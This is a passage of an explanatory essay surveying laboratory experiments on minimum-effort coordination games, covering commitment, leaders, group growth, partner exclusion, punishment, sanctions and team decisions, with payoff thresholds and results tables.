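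The theory suggests why binding promises make such a difference. If the posted numbers were only messages, and players chose again after the deadline, Bob could not rely on Alice's 7 and all the old equilibria would return. The timing of revisions also matters. If everyone could revise only at the same moments, the last of those moments would be an ordinary minimum-effort game, with each player guessing what the others were about to do. If players could revise whenever they liked, anyone could cut their effort just before time ran out. Deck and Nikiforakis saw this happen in both groups that failed even though all six members could watch each other.

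*Coordination via Delay* (Jin, Zhou and Brandenburger, 2020) studied a weaker device, the option to postpone a choice, in a minimum-effort game with two effort levels. Someone who wants the safe option can take it immediately, so a player who waits is probably hoping to choose high effort. Once everyone has waited, each player has some evidence about what all the others intend, without anyone having made a promise. Adding the option to wait significantly increased the number of efficient outcomes, and a clear majority of players used it as the theory predicts.

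### Which kinds of talk achieved most

Gradual commitment ranks first because it did better than non-binding talk when researchers tested both in the same game. It also requires the most, because something has to hold players to their final number, as a computer does in the laboratory.

The other methods are harder to rank because some were tested in much harder games. The table lists the more successful methods higher. It also shows how confident a player had to be that each other player would choose high effort (or the risky action) before choosing it too was the better option.

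| Form of talk | Group size | Confidence needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players send messages (Cooper and colleagues) | 2 | 80% | Coordination failure disappeared |
| Advice read aloud to everyone (Chaudhuri and colleagues) | 8 | 91% | Groups reached the efficient outcome |
| One player sends messages, both under oath (Jacquemet and colleagues) | 2 | 96% | About 80% of outcomes efficient |
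| Everyone announces a number (Blume and Ortmann) | 9 | 92% | Most players at 7 in 6 of 8 groups |
| One player sends messages (Cooper and colleagues) | 2 | 80% | 65% of outcomes efficient |
| Advice read privately (Chaudhuri and colleagues) | 8 | 91% | Groups did not reach the efficient outcome |

Free chat among four people would rank near the top when cooperation was clearly worthwhile, and at the bottom when it was barely worthwhile. However, the confidence needed in a repeated prisoner's dilemma is not comparable with that in the other experiments.

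The methods near the top of the table let each player know both what the others intended and what they had heard. With one-way messages or private advice, players had to guess. The largest groups in the table had nine members. In a group of fifteen with the 1990 payoffs, each promise to choose 7 would have to be about 95% reliable for choosing 7 to be a player's best option, but Blume and Ortmann's players kept only about 86% of their promises in the first round.

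## Experiments with leaders

In most of the experiments so far, no member of the group had a special role. Economists have also tested whether a leader can help, but "leader" can mean several things. A leader may choose an effort before the others, who can see it. A leader may only recommend an effort and be free to choose a different one. Or a leader may manage the group, writing messages to its members and sometimes setting their bonus.

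### Moving first

Once a leader has visibly chosen 7, each follower only has to guess what the other followers will do. *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game* (Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt, 2013) points out that the followers' doubts are then similar to those in a group with one fewer member. For 7 to be a better choice than 1, each player whose choice is still unknown must be likely enough to choose 7. The table gives the minimum probability, using the 1990 payoffs.

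| Group size | Nobody moves first | The leader has chosen 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | No doubt remains |
| 3 | 71% | 50% |
| 4 | 79% | 71% |
| 10 | 93% | 92% |
| 15 | 95% | 95% |

The benefit is large in small groups but almost disappears in groups of ten. The leader gets none of it, since the leader still depends on every follower. Going first is therefore as risky as before, unless the example itself makes the followers more willing to choose a high number.

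Cartwright and colleagues ran an experiment with leaders at the University of Kent. Groups of four played ten rounds, and after each round players learned only the lowest effort anyone in their group had chosen. The computer picked the leader in 24 groups, and in another 24 the leader was whoever chose first.

Followers responded to the leader's choice. On average they chose about half a step lower than the leader, and when the leader chose 7 they averaged 5.5. Without a leader, players averaged 3.0 in groups of four and 4.2 in groups of three, so the leader's example seems to have raised choices by more than removing doubt about one player would.

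But the payoff depends on the least willing follower. When leaders picked by the computer chose 7, the average follower chose 5.2, yet the leaders' earnings imply an average group minimum of only 3.7. For leaders who volunteered, the figures were 5.7 and 4.6. Leaders who chose 7 earned about 73 cents a round in terms of the 1990 table, barely more than the 70 cents they could have guaranteed by choosing 1. Their followers earned about 88 cents. Unsurprisingly, leaders chose 7 only a third of the time and 1 a quarter of the time.

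Volunteers did not lead noticeably better than leaders picked by the computer. Cartwright and colleagues suggest that many people who believed in leading by example preferred to let somebody else do it, which makes sense because followers earned more than leaders.

The most encouraging result is that some led groups recovered after failing. Of the 37 led groups whose minimum fell to 1 at some point, 12 later reached 5 or more, each time after a leader had chosen 6 or 7. None of the roughly two dozen leaderless groups that fell to 1 recovered to that level. By the tenth round, groups of four with a leader were earning almost as much as leaderless groups of three, roughly as one would expect from the table.

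Leaders may help larger groups too. Cartwright and colleagues mention early results from 2009 by Coelho, Danilov and Irlenbusch, who studied groups of ten in which the member with the highest score on a test led every round. Effort rose at once and stayed high if everybody learned the minimum after each round, but declined if they did not. Removing uncertainty about one person's effort could hardly have achieved that in a group of ten, so the leader's example must have persuaded people in some other way.

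### Leaders and laggards with different costs

Group members for whom high effort costs less seem like the natural leaders. Brandts, Cooper and Fatas (2006), in *Leadership and Overcoming Coordination Failure with Asymmetric Costs*, tested this idea with 80 groups of four in Valencia. An hour of effort cost an average of 7 points in every group. In some groups everyone paid 7. In others one member paid 1 and three paid 9, or two paid 5 and two paid 9, or three paid 5 and one paid 13.

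For ten rounds, each extra hour in a group's minimum effort earned every member 8 points, and in 77 of the 80 groups the minimum ended at zero. The experimenters then raised the reward to 14 points, more than an hour of effort cost any player. Players saw all four members' efforts after each round, so anyone who raised their effort early set an example, even though nobody formally moved first.

Brandts and colleagues counted players as strong leaders if they immediately raised their effort by at least 20 of the 40 possible hours. Nine rounds later, the minimum effort averaged 4 hours in groups with no strong leader, only 8 in groups with one, 11 in groups with two, and 24 in groups with three.

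Members with the lowest cost were not especially likely to volunteer. In groups where one member had a cost of 1 and the others had a cost of 9, half of the low-cost members became strong leaders, compared with 68% of the high-cost members, who risked nine times as much. Volunteering at this stage depended instead on how many others in the group had the same cost. About 45% of players with a unique cost became strong leaders, compared with more than 60% of those who shared a cost with at least two others. Perhaps people find it easier to guess what others will do when those others are in the same position.

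In later rounds the cost itself mattered more, because players with high costs were slower to follow. If the whole group adds an hour, a player who pays 13 points for it earns 14, a gain of one point. To make trying worthwhile, that player has to be about 98% sure that each of the other three will add the hour too. Groups with one such member averaged a minimum of 12.7 hours in the ten rounds after the increase, compared with 18.6 in groups where one member paid 1 point and three paid 9. The difference is only suggestive, and it narrowed in the last ten rounds.

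### Choosing more than one expects of others

Some players seem to lead even when nobody can see them. In *Leading to Efficient Coordination*, Feri, Gantner and colleagues (2022) asked 248 students in Innsbruck to predict, before each of 30 rounds, the lowest effort among the other three members of their group. Efforts ranged from 110 to 170. Each player earned one point per unit of the group minimum and lost either 0.5 or 0.1 points per unit of their own effort, depending on the block of ten rounds.

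The predictions were mostly accurate, but players chose more than they predicted. The excess averaged 5.6 to 9.6 units in the first five rounds, depending on the version of the game, and less than one unit in the last five. It was larger among players who said they trusted strangers and among those who did well on a short reasoning test. Risk aversion made no clear difference.

Feri and colleagues interpret the excess as an attempt to pull the group upwards. At the lower cost, the belief threshold is only 10%, so the most profitable number can be well above the player's best guess, which explains some of the excess without any such attempt. At the higher cost, the threshold is 50%, so the most profitable number should be close to the best guess. Players who began at the higher cost still exceeded their predictions by 5.6 to 7.9 units, which makes the interpretation plausible there.

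A player who persists in choosing 170 while the minimum is 140 loses 15 points a round at the higher effort cost and 3 at the lower. If the others then move up to 170, one round at that level makes up for one round of waiting at the higher cost, as in the 1990 game, and for nine rounds at the lower.

Most of the groups ended at the highest effort. In groups that had not settled by the last few rounds, the persistent players gave up and matched the effort they expected from the others, because too few rounds remained to recover the cost of holding out.

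### Recommending an effort

A leader can make a recommendation without giving up any earnings, which makes recommendations attractive but also weak. *Communication, Leadership and Coordination Failure* (Dong, Montero and Possajennikov, 2015) compared recommendations with visible choices in a game with a benefit-cost ratio of only 1.2. Groups of four in Nottingham chose 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours. Everyone earned 200 points if all chose 0, and 240 if all chose 40, but a player who chose 40 while somebody else chose 0 earned nothing.

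One member, picked at random, led for ten rounds. In 14 groups, the leader suggested a number, and then all four members chose at the same time. In another 14, the leader chose first and the others saw the choice. By the tenth round, the minimum was above zero in four of the groups with suggestions and five of the groups with visible choices, compared with only three of 35 groups without a leader. Leaders helped a little, but we can't tell from this experiment which kind helped more.

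In the first round, six of the 14 leaders who made a suggestion chose a different number themselves. The average suggestion was 30 hours, but the leaders' average effort was about 21. Their followers matched the suggestion exactly more often (29 of 42) and chose 25 hours on average. Over the ten rounds, followers responded less to suggestions than to visible choices.

At a matching rate of 69%, three followers who decide independently will all match the leader only about a third of the time. With these payoffs, a leader who chooses 40 instead of 0 needs a five-in-six chance that all three will follow, so each must follow with a probability of about 94%. If two follow and the third stays at 0, the leader and the two who followed earn nothing for the round instead of the 200 points each could have had, which gives them a good reason not to try again.

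Dong and colleagues asked each follower to state in advance how they would respond to every possible suggestion or choice by the leader. The two most common plans were to match the leader and to choose zero whatever the leader did, and the second became more common over time. Given the mix of plans in the first round, zero was already the most profitable choice for both leaders and followers. Leaders were also partly responsible for the low minimums, because in 22 of the 58 groups that had a leader at some stage, a different choice by the leader would have raised the minimum in that first round.

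The other 30 of those 58 groups got a leader only after ten rounds without one. In 27 of them, the minimum had fallen to zero by then. Average effort in those 27 groups rose briefly when the leader appeared, but ten rounds later the minimum was still zero in all of them. Cartwright's leaders had helped about a third of failed groups recover, but with a benefit-cost ratio of 2. At that ratio, a follower who has seen the leader choose the highest effort needs to be 71% sure that each of the other two followers will choose it too for matching the leader to be worthwhile, compared with 91% in Nottingham.

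### Managers who write to their group

In a 2007 experiment by Brandts and Cooper, one participant acted as manager and could both raise the members' bonus and send them messages. Messages improved coordination more than higher pay did, though they often failed too. *Legitimacy, Communication and Leadership in the Turnaround Game* (Brandts, Cooper and Weber, 2014) reports that 9 of 27 groups whose managers could write to them failed completely in the last five rounds.

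The managers in the 2007 experiment controlled both the bonus and the messages, so their effects were hard to separate. The 2014 experiment varied them independently. At Florida State University, 59 groups of five played six rounds with the same payoffs as in Nottingham, and all but four ended with a minimum of zero. Some groups then got a leader, who could type a message to everyone before each of the next twelve rounds and otherwise played like the rest. The experimenters also raised the bonus in about half the groups, increasing the benefit-cost ratio from 1.2 to 2. The table shows the average group minimum in the last six rounds, out of a possible 40 hours.

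| Leader | Same bonus | Higher bonus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.2 |
| Picked at random | 19.8 | 30.3 |
| Elected by the group | 25.5 | 38.7 |

Messages from a randomly chosen leader raised the minimum effort almost four times as much as the bonus alone did. With an elected leader and a higher bonus, every group stayed at the highest effort level for a long stretch.

Elections helped because the elected leaders sent more of the kinds of message that worked. They may have done so because they felt more responsible for the result. Groups preferred candidates who had done well in a trivia quiz or had chosen high efforts earlier, but neither quality made someone a better leader. Followers also responded no more strongly to a given message when they had elected its sender.

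The Florida groups were larger than the ones in Nottingham and learned only the minimum after each round. Their effort had also fallen to zero under the same payoffs. Yet many of them recovered with a randomly chosen leader and no extra money, while none of the Nottingham groups did. The most obvious difference is that the Nottingham leaders could send only a number, whereas a leader who can write sentences can explain why everyone should raise their effort and why they should do it now. However, the Florida groups had failed for only six rounds instead of ten, and the two studies drew on different students, so these differences may also have affected the results.

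### After a request that failed

Leaders who ask for high effort and don't get it may find it harder to ask again. Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020), in *Fool Me Once*, studied this in a related game with five investors and an adviser. Each investor could keep 7 points or invest them. Investing paid one point for each person who invested, plus between 0 and 5 points depending on the quality of the project, so someone who invested alone got back less than 7 points even from the best project. The adviser had a fairly good idea of the quality and recommended whether to invest. However, the adviser usually earned most if everyone invested, even in some projects that were bad for the investors.

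Investors became less likely to follow an adviser whose earlier recommendation had lost them money, whether the project was poor or it was good but too few people had invested. Advisers seem to have understood this risk, because they often passed up chances to recommend investing. Investors were more likely to follow advisers who recommended it less often. When advisers moved to new groups that knew their record, investors there still held the bad advice against them.

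The adviser's private information explained only part of the recommendation's effect. In another version, the investors knew as much about the project as the adviser did, and they still responded strongly to the recommendation because they could infer from it what the other investors were likely to do.

This is not a minimum-effort game, since one person who stays out lowers each investor's payoff by only one point. The problem would probably be worse in a minimum-effort game, where one person can spoil the result for everyone. A leader who asks fifteen people for the highest effort will often fail at the first attempt, and may lose credibility even though everyone would have been better off if they had all followed the advice.

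### Who gets the credit

Group members are not good at judging how much their leader contributed. In *The Illusion of Leadership* (Weber, Camerer and colleagues, 2001), groups played two or three rounds, and then one randomly picked member gave a short speech written by the researchers, urging everyone to choose the efficient action. Pairs then did well and groups of ten did badly, as the researchers had predicted from group size alone.

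Members of small groups credited their leader with the group's success, and members of large groups blamed theirs for its failure, although the leaders had done the same thing. Weber and colleagues connect this with the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining results by people's qualities when the situation explains them better.

The illusion could easily mislead anyone who studies real successes. Even if a speech had no effect, most leaders of pairs would look effective, because 86% of the pairs in the earlier table of group sizes reached the highest effort with no leader. Nearly all leaders of groups of nine or more would look like failures. A company that promoted a pair's leader to run a large division would probably be disappointed, and one that replaced a large group's leader might gain nothing. To judge a leader, one needs to know how similar groups did without a leader.

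It is also hard to isolate a leader's effect when leaders emerge by themselves. The groups in Valencia with three or four strong leaders did best, but they may have started with more optimists, who would also have been willing followers. In Kent, a leader was more likely to choose 7 if the previous round had gone well, so Cartwright and colleagues looked separately at the first round, before any group had a history. Followers of a leader who chose 7 averaged 5.2 in that round, compared with about 4.3 for players without a leader, so the leader's example had some effect of its own. The researchers in the Florida experiment avoided the problem more directly by deciding which groups would have a leader.

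## Experiments with group growth, exclusion and punishment

Leaders, messages and bonuses don't change who is in a group. But many real groups start small and add members gradually, and many can exclude or punish a careless member. Economists have tested these methods too, and two of them got groups of twelve or more to an effort of 7, which no fixed group of that size had reached.

### Growing a group from a pair

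Pairs nearly always coordinate, so Weber tried starting with a pair and adding people slowly. He ran 22 rounds with twelve students, using his version of the 1990 payoffs. Only two students played in the first five or six rounds. The others joined almost always one at a time, on a schedule that everyone had seen, and all twelve played in the last four or five rounds. Waiting students got a fixed payment, and Weber kept its size secret so that it would not suggest a target.

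In nine sessions, the waiting students sat in the room and saw every minimum. In three others, they waited elsewhere and joined without knowing how the group had done. The table shows each group's minimum in its fourth round with twelve members.

| How the group reached twelve | Group minimums in the fourth round at that size |
|---|---|
| Started with twelve | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 |
| Grew, and newcomers knew the history | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 7 |
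| Grew, and newcomers did not know the history | 1, 1, 1 |

The group at 4 in the top row later fell to 1, like the other four. Of the nine groups whose newcomers knew the history, five held a minimum of 3 or more for at least two rounds at full size, and three of those five held a minimum of 7. Even the groups that eventually fell to 1 stayed above it until they had at least nine members.

Growth helps because players have fewer people to doubt at once. In a new group of twelve, a student should choose 7 over 1 only if each of the other eleven is at least about 94% likely to choose 7. But if a twelfth person joins eleven who have just chosen 7 together and are sure of one another, each of the eleven should choose 7 again if the newcomer is at least 50% likely to choose it.

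A newcomer who has watched a group choose 7 for several rounds is probably more likely than not to choose 7, but one who has seen no earlier rounds may not be. In each session with uninformed newcomers, at least six of the ten chose a number below 7 in their first round. The minimum choice in those groups had fallen below 7 by the time they had four members, and to 1 by the time they had eight.

Growth was risky even when the newcomers were informed. Across all twelve sessions, 24 of the 34 falls in the minimum came in a round when the group grew. In one session the members apparently expected the minimum to drop by one step whenever somebody joined, and several lowered their choices in advance. The minimum also fell in one of the last two rounds in four of the five successful groups. If each session counts as one observation, chance alone would produce an advantage this large over the groups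 that started with twelve about one time in ten. That is weak evidence on its own, but large groups had failed so regularly elsewhere that three with a minimum of 7 are hard to attribute to luck.

Weber also ran four sessions in which one participant, acting as manager, decided how fast to add people. All four managers went too fast at first, and the minimum fell. Two of them then started again, grew the group more slowly, and reached twelve members with minimums of 6 and 7.

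### Merging groups with different histories

A merger adds several people at once, and they bring a precedent of their own. Marc Knez and Colin Camerer tested this in 1994 by merging pairs of small groups. Fehr (2011) reports in *The Persistence of "Bad" Precedents and the Need for Communication* that 80% of the merged groups ended at the lowest effort. The ten groups of six in Weber's table of group sizes come from Knez and Camerer, and 80% of them were also at 1, the lowest effort. If these are the merged groups, the table is weaker evidence than it looks about how a new group of six would do.

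Fehr ran his own merger experiment with 204 students in Berlin. Groups of three played ten rounds with a benefit-cost ratio of 1.6. By the end, 19% were at the highest effort and 35% at the lowest. He then merged each of the better groups in a session with one of the worse ones, told each group the other's minimum effort in the last round, and had the six players continue together for ten more rounds.

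The members of the weaker groups tried to adapt. In the first round after the merger, their average effort was close to the minimum the stronger groups had reached. But about a fifth of them did not raise their effort at all, and one such person is enough to hold back a group of six. When members could not communicate, effort declined and most merged groups settled at a low level.

The belief threshold for each newcomer is higher in a merger than when a group adds one person. Suppose the three members of a strong group trust each other completely. With Fehr's payoffs, each member prefers the highest effort to the lowest only if they are at least 62.5% sure that a single newcomer will also choose the highest effort. If three newcomers join, each member must be about 85% sure of each one.

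Most merged groups reached the highest effort when every member could announce a planned effort before each round. In another version, members voted on whether to buy this option for 20 points each per round, and the computer followed the vote of one randomly chosen member. Groups that bought messages earned an average of 281 points per member per round after the fee, compared with 254 for groups with free messages and 210 for groups that were never offered messages. Kirchsteiger and colleagues had found that people sent fewer messages when they were charged for each one. Here the fee covered a message from every member, so no one had to guess what another member's silence meant.

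Yet only 49 of 96 students voted to buy messages. Support was 69% among those whose last effort before the merger had been below the median, and 36% among those above it. Students from successful groups seem to have thought that coordination was easy because it had been easy for them. Fehr let some groups vote again after the ten rounds. In the groups that had failed, 28% of members voted for messages, and none of those groups got them.

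### Raising the stakes gradually

Another way to start small is to keep the group the same size and begin with less at risk. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tested this in *One Step at a Time*, with 64 groups of four in Beijing. In each round, every player had 20 points and contributed either a fixed stake or nothing. If all four contributed, each got back twice the stake. Otherwise, anyone who had contributed lost their stake. Players learned only whether all four had contributed.

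In the last six of twelve rounds, every group faced the same high stake, usually 14 points, but the groups reached that stake in different ways.

| Stakes in the first six rounds | Groups that succeeded in the last round |
|---|---|
| High from the start | 3 of 18 |
| 2 points, then a jump to the high stake | 6 of 18 |
| 2 points, rising by 2 each round | 11 of 18 |

The remaining ten groups also faced high stakes from the start but received a larger fee for turning up. They did not do reliably better than the other groups that started with high stakes, so the gradual groups' advantage did not come from the money they had already earned.

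In the first round, more than 90% of players contributed at a stake of 2, compared with about 60% at the high stake. If four players decide independently at those rates, all four will contribute about 66% of the time at the low stake and 13% at the high stake, which is close to what happened. The size of the stake should make no difference to a player who cares only about average earnings, because the possible gain always equals the possible loss. Contributing is worthwhile at any stake if there is at least an even chance that the other three will contribute. Players evidently expected more of each other, or worried less about losing, when the stake was small.

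After six rounds, about 70% of groups were succeeding, both where the stake had stayed at 2 and where it had risen gradually. The jump to the high stake then reduced individual contributions by only about 15 percentage points but cut the success rate by about 40. Many of those who stopped contributing were in groups that had been succeeding, and each group could lose only one contributor before it failed. Groups that failed in one round rarely succeeded in the next.

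Players' trust did not last when they changed partners. Ye and colleagues later shuffled everyone into new groups at the high stake. At first, 86% of the players who had experienced gradual stakes contributed, compared with 74% of the others, but the difference had disappeared by the second round. The gradual-stakes players' optimism had been about their former partners, and because of it they earned slightly less than the others over the rest of the experiment.

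### Choosing partners

In all these experiments, a player who met a careless member could only accept the low minimum or waste effort. Riedl and colleagues gave players a third option, which was to stop dealing with that person. In each of 30 rounds, students chose an effort from 1 to 7 and also named the group members they wanted to interact with. Two members interacted only if each had named the other. A player's payoff was

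payoff = (number of partners ÷ number of other members) × (payoff from the 1990 table)

where the minimum in the table was now the lowest effort among the player and their own partners. If everybody interacted with everybody, this was the ordinary game.

The researchers compared these groups with fixed groups of 8 and 24 that had no choice of partners.

| | 8, fixed | 8, partner choice | 24, fixed | 24, partner choice |
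|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 8 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Average effort | 4.00 | 6.85 | 1.78 | 6.83 |
| Average minimum | 2.93 | 6.27 | 1.00 | 5.41 |
| Share of possible earnings | 61% | 88% | 48% | 78% |

Nine of the ten groups of eight with partner choice reached a minimum of 7 within ten rounds. Two of the three groups of 24 did too, and in the third, one person caused the occasional drops in the minimum. The results for the groups of 24 are by far the best for groups of that size, but they come from only three groups.

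Theory had not predicted these results. Riedl and colleagues calculated that stochastic stability still favours everyone choosing 1 and interacting with everyone else. The freedom to choose partners also adds a huge number of new equilibria, which might have made coordination harder.

An example shows why coordination became easier when members could drop a low contributor. Suppose seven members of a group of eight choose 7 and one chooses 3. If they all interact, each of the seven earns 50 points. A member who drops the low contributor keeps six partners who all chose 7, and earns six-sevenths of 130 points, or about 111. The low contributor earns 90 if the others stay and nothing if they all leave.

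The students behaved much as this example suggests. In the groups of eight, members dropped only 0.6% of partners who had chosen at least as much effort as they had. They dropped 24% of those who had chosen less, and 39% of those whose effort was the lowest among their partners. More than 70% of the low contributors who were dropped then raised their effort, and most kept asking to interact with the person who had dropped them.

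In about half the cases, dropping a partner reduced a member's own earnings for that round. If a group has two low contributors, for instance, dropping only one leaves a player with fewer partners without raising the minimum effort. Students may have accepted the loss because they expected the dropped partner to return with higher effort, or because they were annoyed.

Members excluded each other less as effort rose. In the groups of 24, the share of possible partnerships that formed fell from 88% in the first round to 59% in the third, then climbed to at least 97% from the eleventh round on. However, some members of the third group permanently excluded the student whose repeated lapses caused its drops. On average, only five of the 23 others were willing to interact with this student in a given round, compared with about 21 for everyone else.

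Riedl and colleagues could not measure how much of the improvement came from being dropped and how much from seeing others choose 7, because almost every low contributor lost a partner, leaving too few others for comparison. But students in the fixed groups of eight also saw each other's choices and started with similar efforts, and low choices spread in those groups.

In a larger group, a member who excludes someone loses a smaller share of their possible partnerships. Dropping one person removes one of seven in a group of eight, but only one of 23 in a group of 24, although the larger group will usually contain more people to drop.

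Exclusion works in this experiment because, under the payoff formula, an excluded person loses the benefit and can no longer lower the minimum for those who remain. The first effect gives careless members a reason to improve, and the second protects careful members, who would otherwise be as exposed as before. Riedl and colleagues give the example of network administrators who cut off poorly protected computers, which seems to have both effects. The islanders of Anarchia can refuse to speak to a neighbour with a low dike, but the water will still come over it. Any lesson for AI developers depends on which of these cases they resemble.

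The students also knew exactly what each person had chosen, and could stop interacting with one person without losing the others. Riedl and colleagues point out that someone with one bad neighbour may have to move house, and so lose the good neighbours too.

### Punishment by fellow players

A group that can't remove a careless member may still be able to punish them. Le Lec, Matthey and Rydval (2012) tested this with 256 students in Jena in *Punishment Fosters Efficiency in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game*. Groups of eight first played eight ordinary rounds with a benefit-cost ratio of 2, and most settled at a low effort. In the next eight rounds, members of twelve groups could buy punishment points after seeing everyone's effort. Each point cost the buyer 10 cents and the target 20 cents. Members of another twelve groups could give points expressing disapproval, which cost nobody anything.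 The last eight groups continued as before.

The minimum was higher in the final round than at the end of the first stage in eight of the twelve groups with punishment, two of the twelve with disapproval and none of the other eight groups. The average minimum was 3.7 with punishment and 2.6 with disapproval. About a third of the groups with punishment reached the highest effort or came close, but four of the six that had fallen to 1 or nearly 1 in the first stage ended up there again.

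An expected fine works like a lower cost of effort. Each step of effort cost 20 cents in this experiment, so a player who chose 1 instead of 7 saved €1.20, which six punishment points would cancel. A player who expected to lose 20 cents for every step below 7 would face the same incentives as the Texas students did when effort was free, and nearly all of those students chose 7.

Members used punishment sparingly, buying 657 points in total, 80% of them in the first four rounds. They directed 90% of the points at people who had chosen less than they had. A few members did most of the punishing. In the groups with free disapproval, members handed out 12,766 points, about half of them from people who had chosen 1 to others who had done the same. This may be why many recipients said the points had no influence on them. But free disapproval may work better in a new group. Le Lec and colleagues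 cite a 2010 experiment by Dugar in which it improved coordination among players with no history of failure.

In the first round with punishment, members kept only about 30% of what they could have earned, after fines and the cost of imposing them. By the last round they kept about 70%, more than members of the ordinary groups. Averaged over all eight rounds, however, the groups with punishment did no better than in the first stage, while the ordinary groups improved by about six percentage points, mainly because their members stopped wasting effort above the minimum. Since the benefit of punishment came only towards the end, it would be worth more to a group that stayed together for longer.

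### When a sanction reveals bad news

The students in Jena could see everyone's effort before anyone imposed a fine. Often only an authority has this information, and people may then try to guess why it acted. Galbiati, Schlag and van der Weele (*Sanctions that Signal*, 2011) studied this in Siena with groups of three. Two members played a minimum-effort game twice, choosing an effort between 110 and 170. Each earned one token per unit of the lower effort and paid 0.85 tokens per unit of their own. The third member earned 0.25 tokens per unit of the lower effort, and so also wanted it to be high.

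The players did not learn the result of the first round before playing the second. In some sessions, the experimenters introduced a sanction for the second round that took half a token from a player for each unit of effort below 170. In others, the third member saw both first-round efforts and decided whether to introduce the same sanction, at a cost of 4 tokens.

Whether the experimenters or the third member introduced the sanction, it reduced the net cost of a unit of effort from 0.85 to 0.35 tokens, and so the belief threshold from 85% to 35%. Players clearly raised their effort when the experimenters introduced it. When the third member introduced it, players who had chosen low efforts in the first round responded about as strongly, but Galbiati and colleagues could not detect an effect on players whose effort had been fairly high.

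A player who chooses high effort and then sees the authority introduce a sanction may conclude that the other player chose low effort. The first player then has less confidence that the other will choose high effort next time, which can offset the lower cost of effort. A player who chose low effort learns nothing about the other player, because their own choice would explain the sanction.

This conclusion was mostly wrong. Third members imposed the sanction in 29 of 49 groups, but the lower first-round effort averaged 135 in those groups and 138 in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The sanction therefore carried almost no information about first-round effort, but it still did harm as a signal.

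The comparison of high-effort players includes only about twenty people or fewer in each condition, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Resentment of the authority could instead explain the effect, but Galbiati and colleagues found little sign of it. They also cite an experiment by Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld on a different kind of public good, in which a mild sanction worked better when group members had voted for it than when the experimenters imposed it. A vote for a sanction shows that many members want to cooperate, whereas an informed outsider's decision to impose one may suggest that members have not been cooperating.

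### Binding members to the lowest proposal

Exclusion and punishment both put pressure on people who may not want to cooperate. *Institution formation in weakest-link games* (Caparrós, Blanco and Finus, 2025) tested an arrangement that forces nobody to do anything they have not agreed to. Groups of eight played with the 1990 payoffs, and in each round they could form an "institution".

Each player first said whether they wanted to join the institution. Everyone then saw how many had volunteered, and the volunteers had to confirm. If even one refused, the institution did not form. If it formed, each member proposed an effort, and the lowest proposal automatically became the effort of every member. Players outside the institution chose their own efforts at the same time. The payoffs still depended on the lowest effort among all eight, so an outsider who chose 1 could still reduce the members'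 payoffs.

When all eight join, proposing 7 carries no risk. If someone else proposes 3, everyone makes, and pays for, an effort of only 3. Proposing less than 7 can lower a player's payoff but never raise it.

When some players stay outside the institution, its members still face some risk, but less than in an ordinary group. If six of the eight join and all propose 7, they depend on only two independent choices and need to be about 71% sure of each outsider, whereas a player in an ordinary group of eight has to be about 91% sure of each of the other seven. The six members therefore face roughly the same problem as a group of three. That is a real improvement, but most of the groups of three in Weber's table were below 7.

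Players formed institutions voluntarily. Having the option to form one stopped the usual decline in effort and raised the group minimum above that of groups without the option, but the groups still fell short of the highest effort. Several refinements of Nash equilibrium that allow for small mistakes had predicted that all eight players would join and choose an effort of 7. Of the theories Caparrós and colleagues compared with the results, only a version of the logit equilibrium in which players make fairly frequent mistakes could explain them.

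## Evidence from teams, managers and real organisations

Nearly all the players in these experiments were students who decided alone, with a few dollars at stake. In a company, a board or committee often makes the decisions, and its members may have years of experience and know each other well. Economists have tested whether these differences matter by changing who plays, and a few have studied real workplaces.

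### Teams that decide together

Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter (2010), in *Efficiency gains from team-based coordination*, ran coordination games with 1,101 participants, in which each player was either one person or a team of three. Their 2008 working paper of the same title gives detailed results for 825 participants.

In Cologne, groups of five players stayed together for 20 rounds with the 1990 payoff table and learned only the group minimum after each round. When a player was a team, its members chatted by computer and then entered a single number. Each member earned the full payoff, and so had the same incentives as someone playing alone. Other groups used a riskier table, in which any player who chose more than the group minimum earned nothing for that round.

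| | Individuals, 1990 table | Teams, 1990 table | Individuals, riskier table | Teams, riskier table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of five players | 18 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Average first choice | 5.98 | 6.53 | 5.37 | 6.37 |
| Average minimum over 20 rounds | 3.91 | 5.79 | 1.30 | 3.42 |
| Rounds in which all five matched | 41% | 69% | 42% | 77% |
| Points per person per round | 92.6 | 114.9 | 53.1 | 85.0 |

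Teams did better than individuals with both payoff tables. In the riskier game, individuals earned less than the 70 points a round they could have guaranteed by always choosing 1. With only six groups of each kind, chance could explain the difference in minimums in this game, but probably not the difference in earnings.

The riskier table makes it very hard to raise the minimum one step at a time. Suppose the minimum has been 5. With the 1990 table, a player should try 6 if there is at least an even chance that the other four will all choose 6 or more. With the riskier table, a player who tries 6 and fails loses all 110 points they would have earned at 5, so that chance has to be at least 92%, which means each of the others must be about 98% likely to choose 6 or more.

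Each group of five teams contained fifteen people, about as many as the 1990 groups that all fell to 1. Part of the improvement comes from having fewer separate decisions. To prefer 7 to 1, a player in a group of fifteen has to be 95% sure that each of the others will choose 7, compared with 84% in a group of five. But individuals in groups of five faced the same threshold as the teams and still did worse, so making decisions jointly also seems to help.

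To find out why, Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter fitted a learning model in which a player keeps a score for each possible choice and updates it after every round, based on what that choice earned or would have earned. With the 1990 table, teams weighted payoffs from choices they had not made 77% as heavily as payoffs they had received, compared with 68% for individuals. Teams also picked the choice with the highest score more consistently, and they were slower to give up on high effort after a failed round.

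How a team reaches its decision probably matters too. Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter describe a 2007 experiment by Gary Charness and Matthew Jackson in which two people acted as one player in a stag hunt, each voting separately for the risky or the safe action. Pairs did better than individuals when one vote for the risky action was enough, and worse when it took both. If each member is 80% likely to vote for the risky action, the pair takes it 96% of the time under the one-vote rule but 64% of the time when both must agree. An organisation in which any one department can veto a costly precaution may therefore be less reliable at taking it than a single person.

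Teams are not more cooperative than individuals in general. In trust games they send or return less money, and in ultimatum games they make lower offers. Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter think that money influences teams' decisions more than individuals'. This helps teams coordinate in a minimum-effort game but would make them cooperate less in a prisoner's dilemma.

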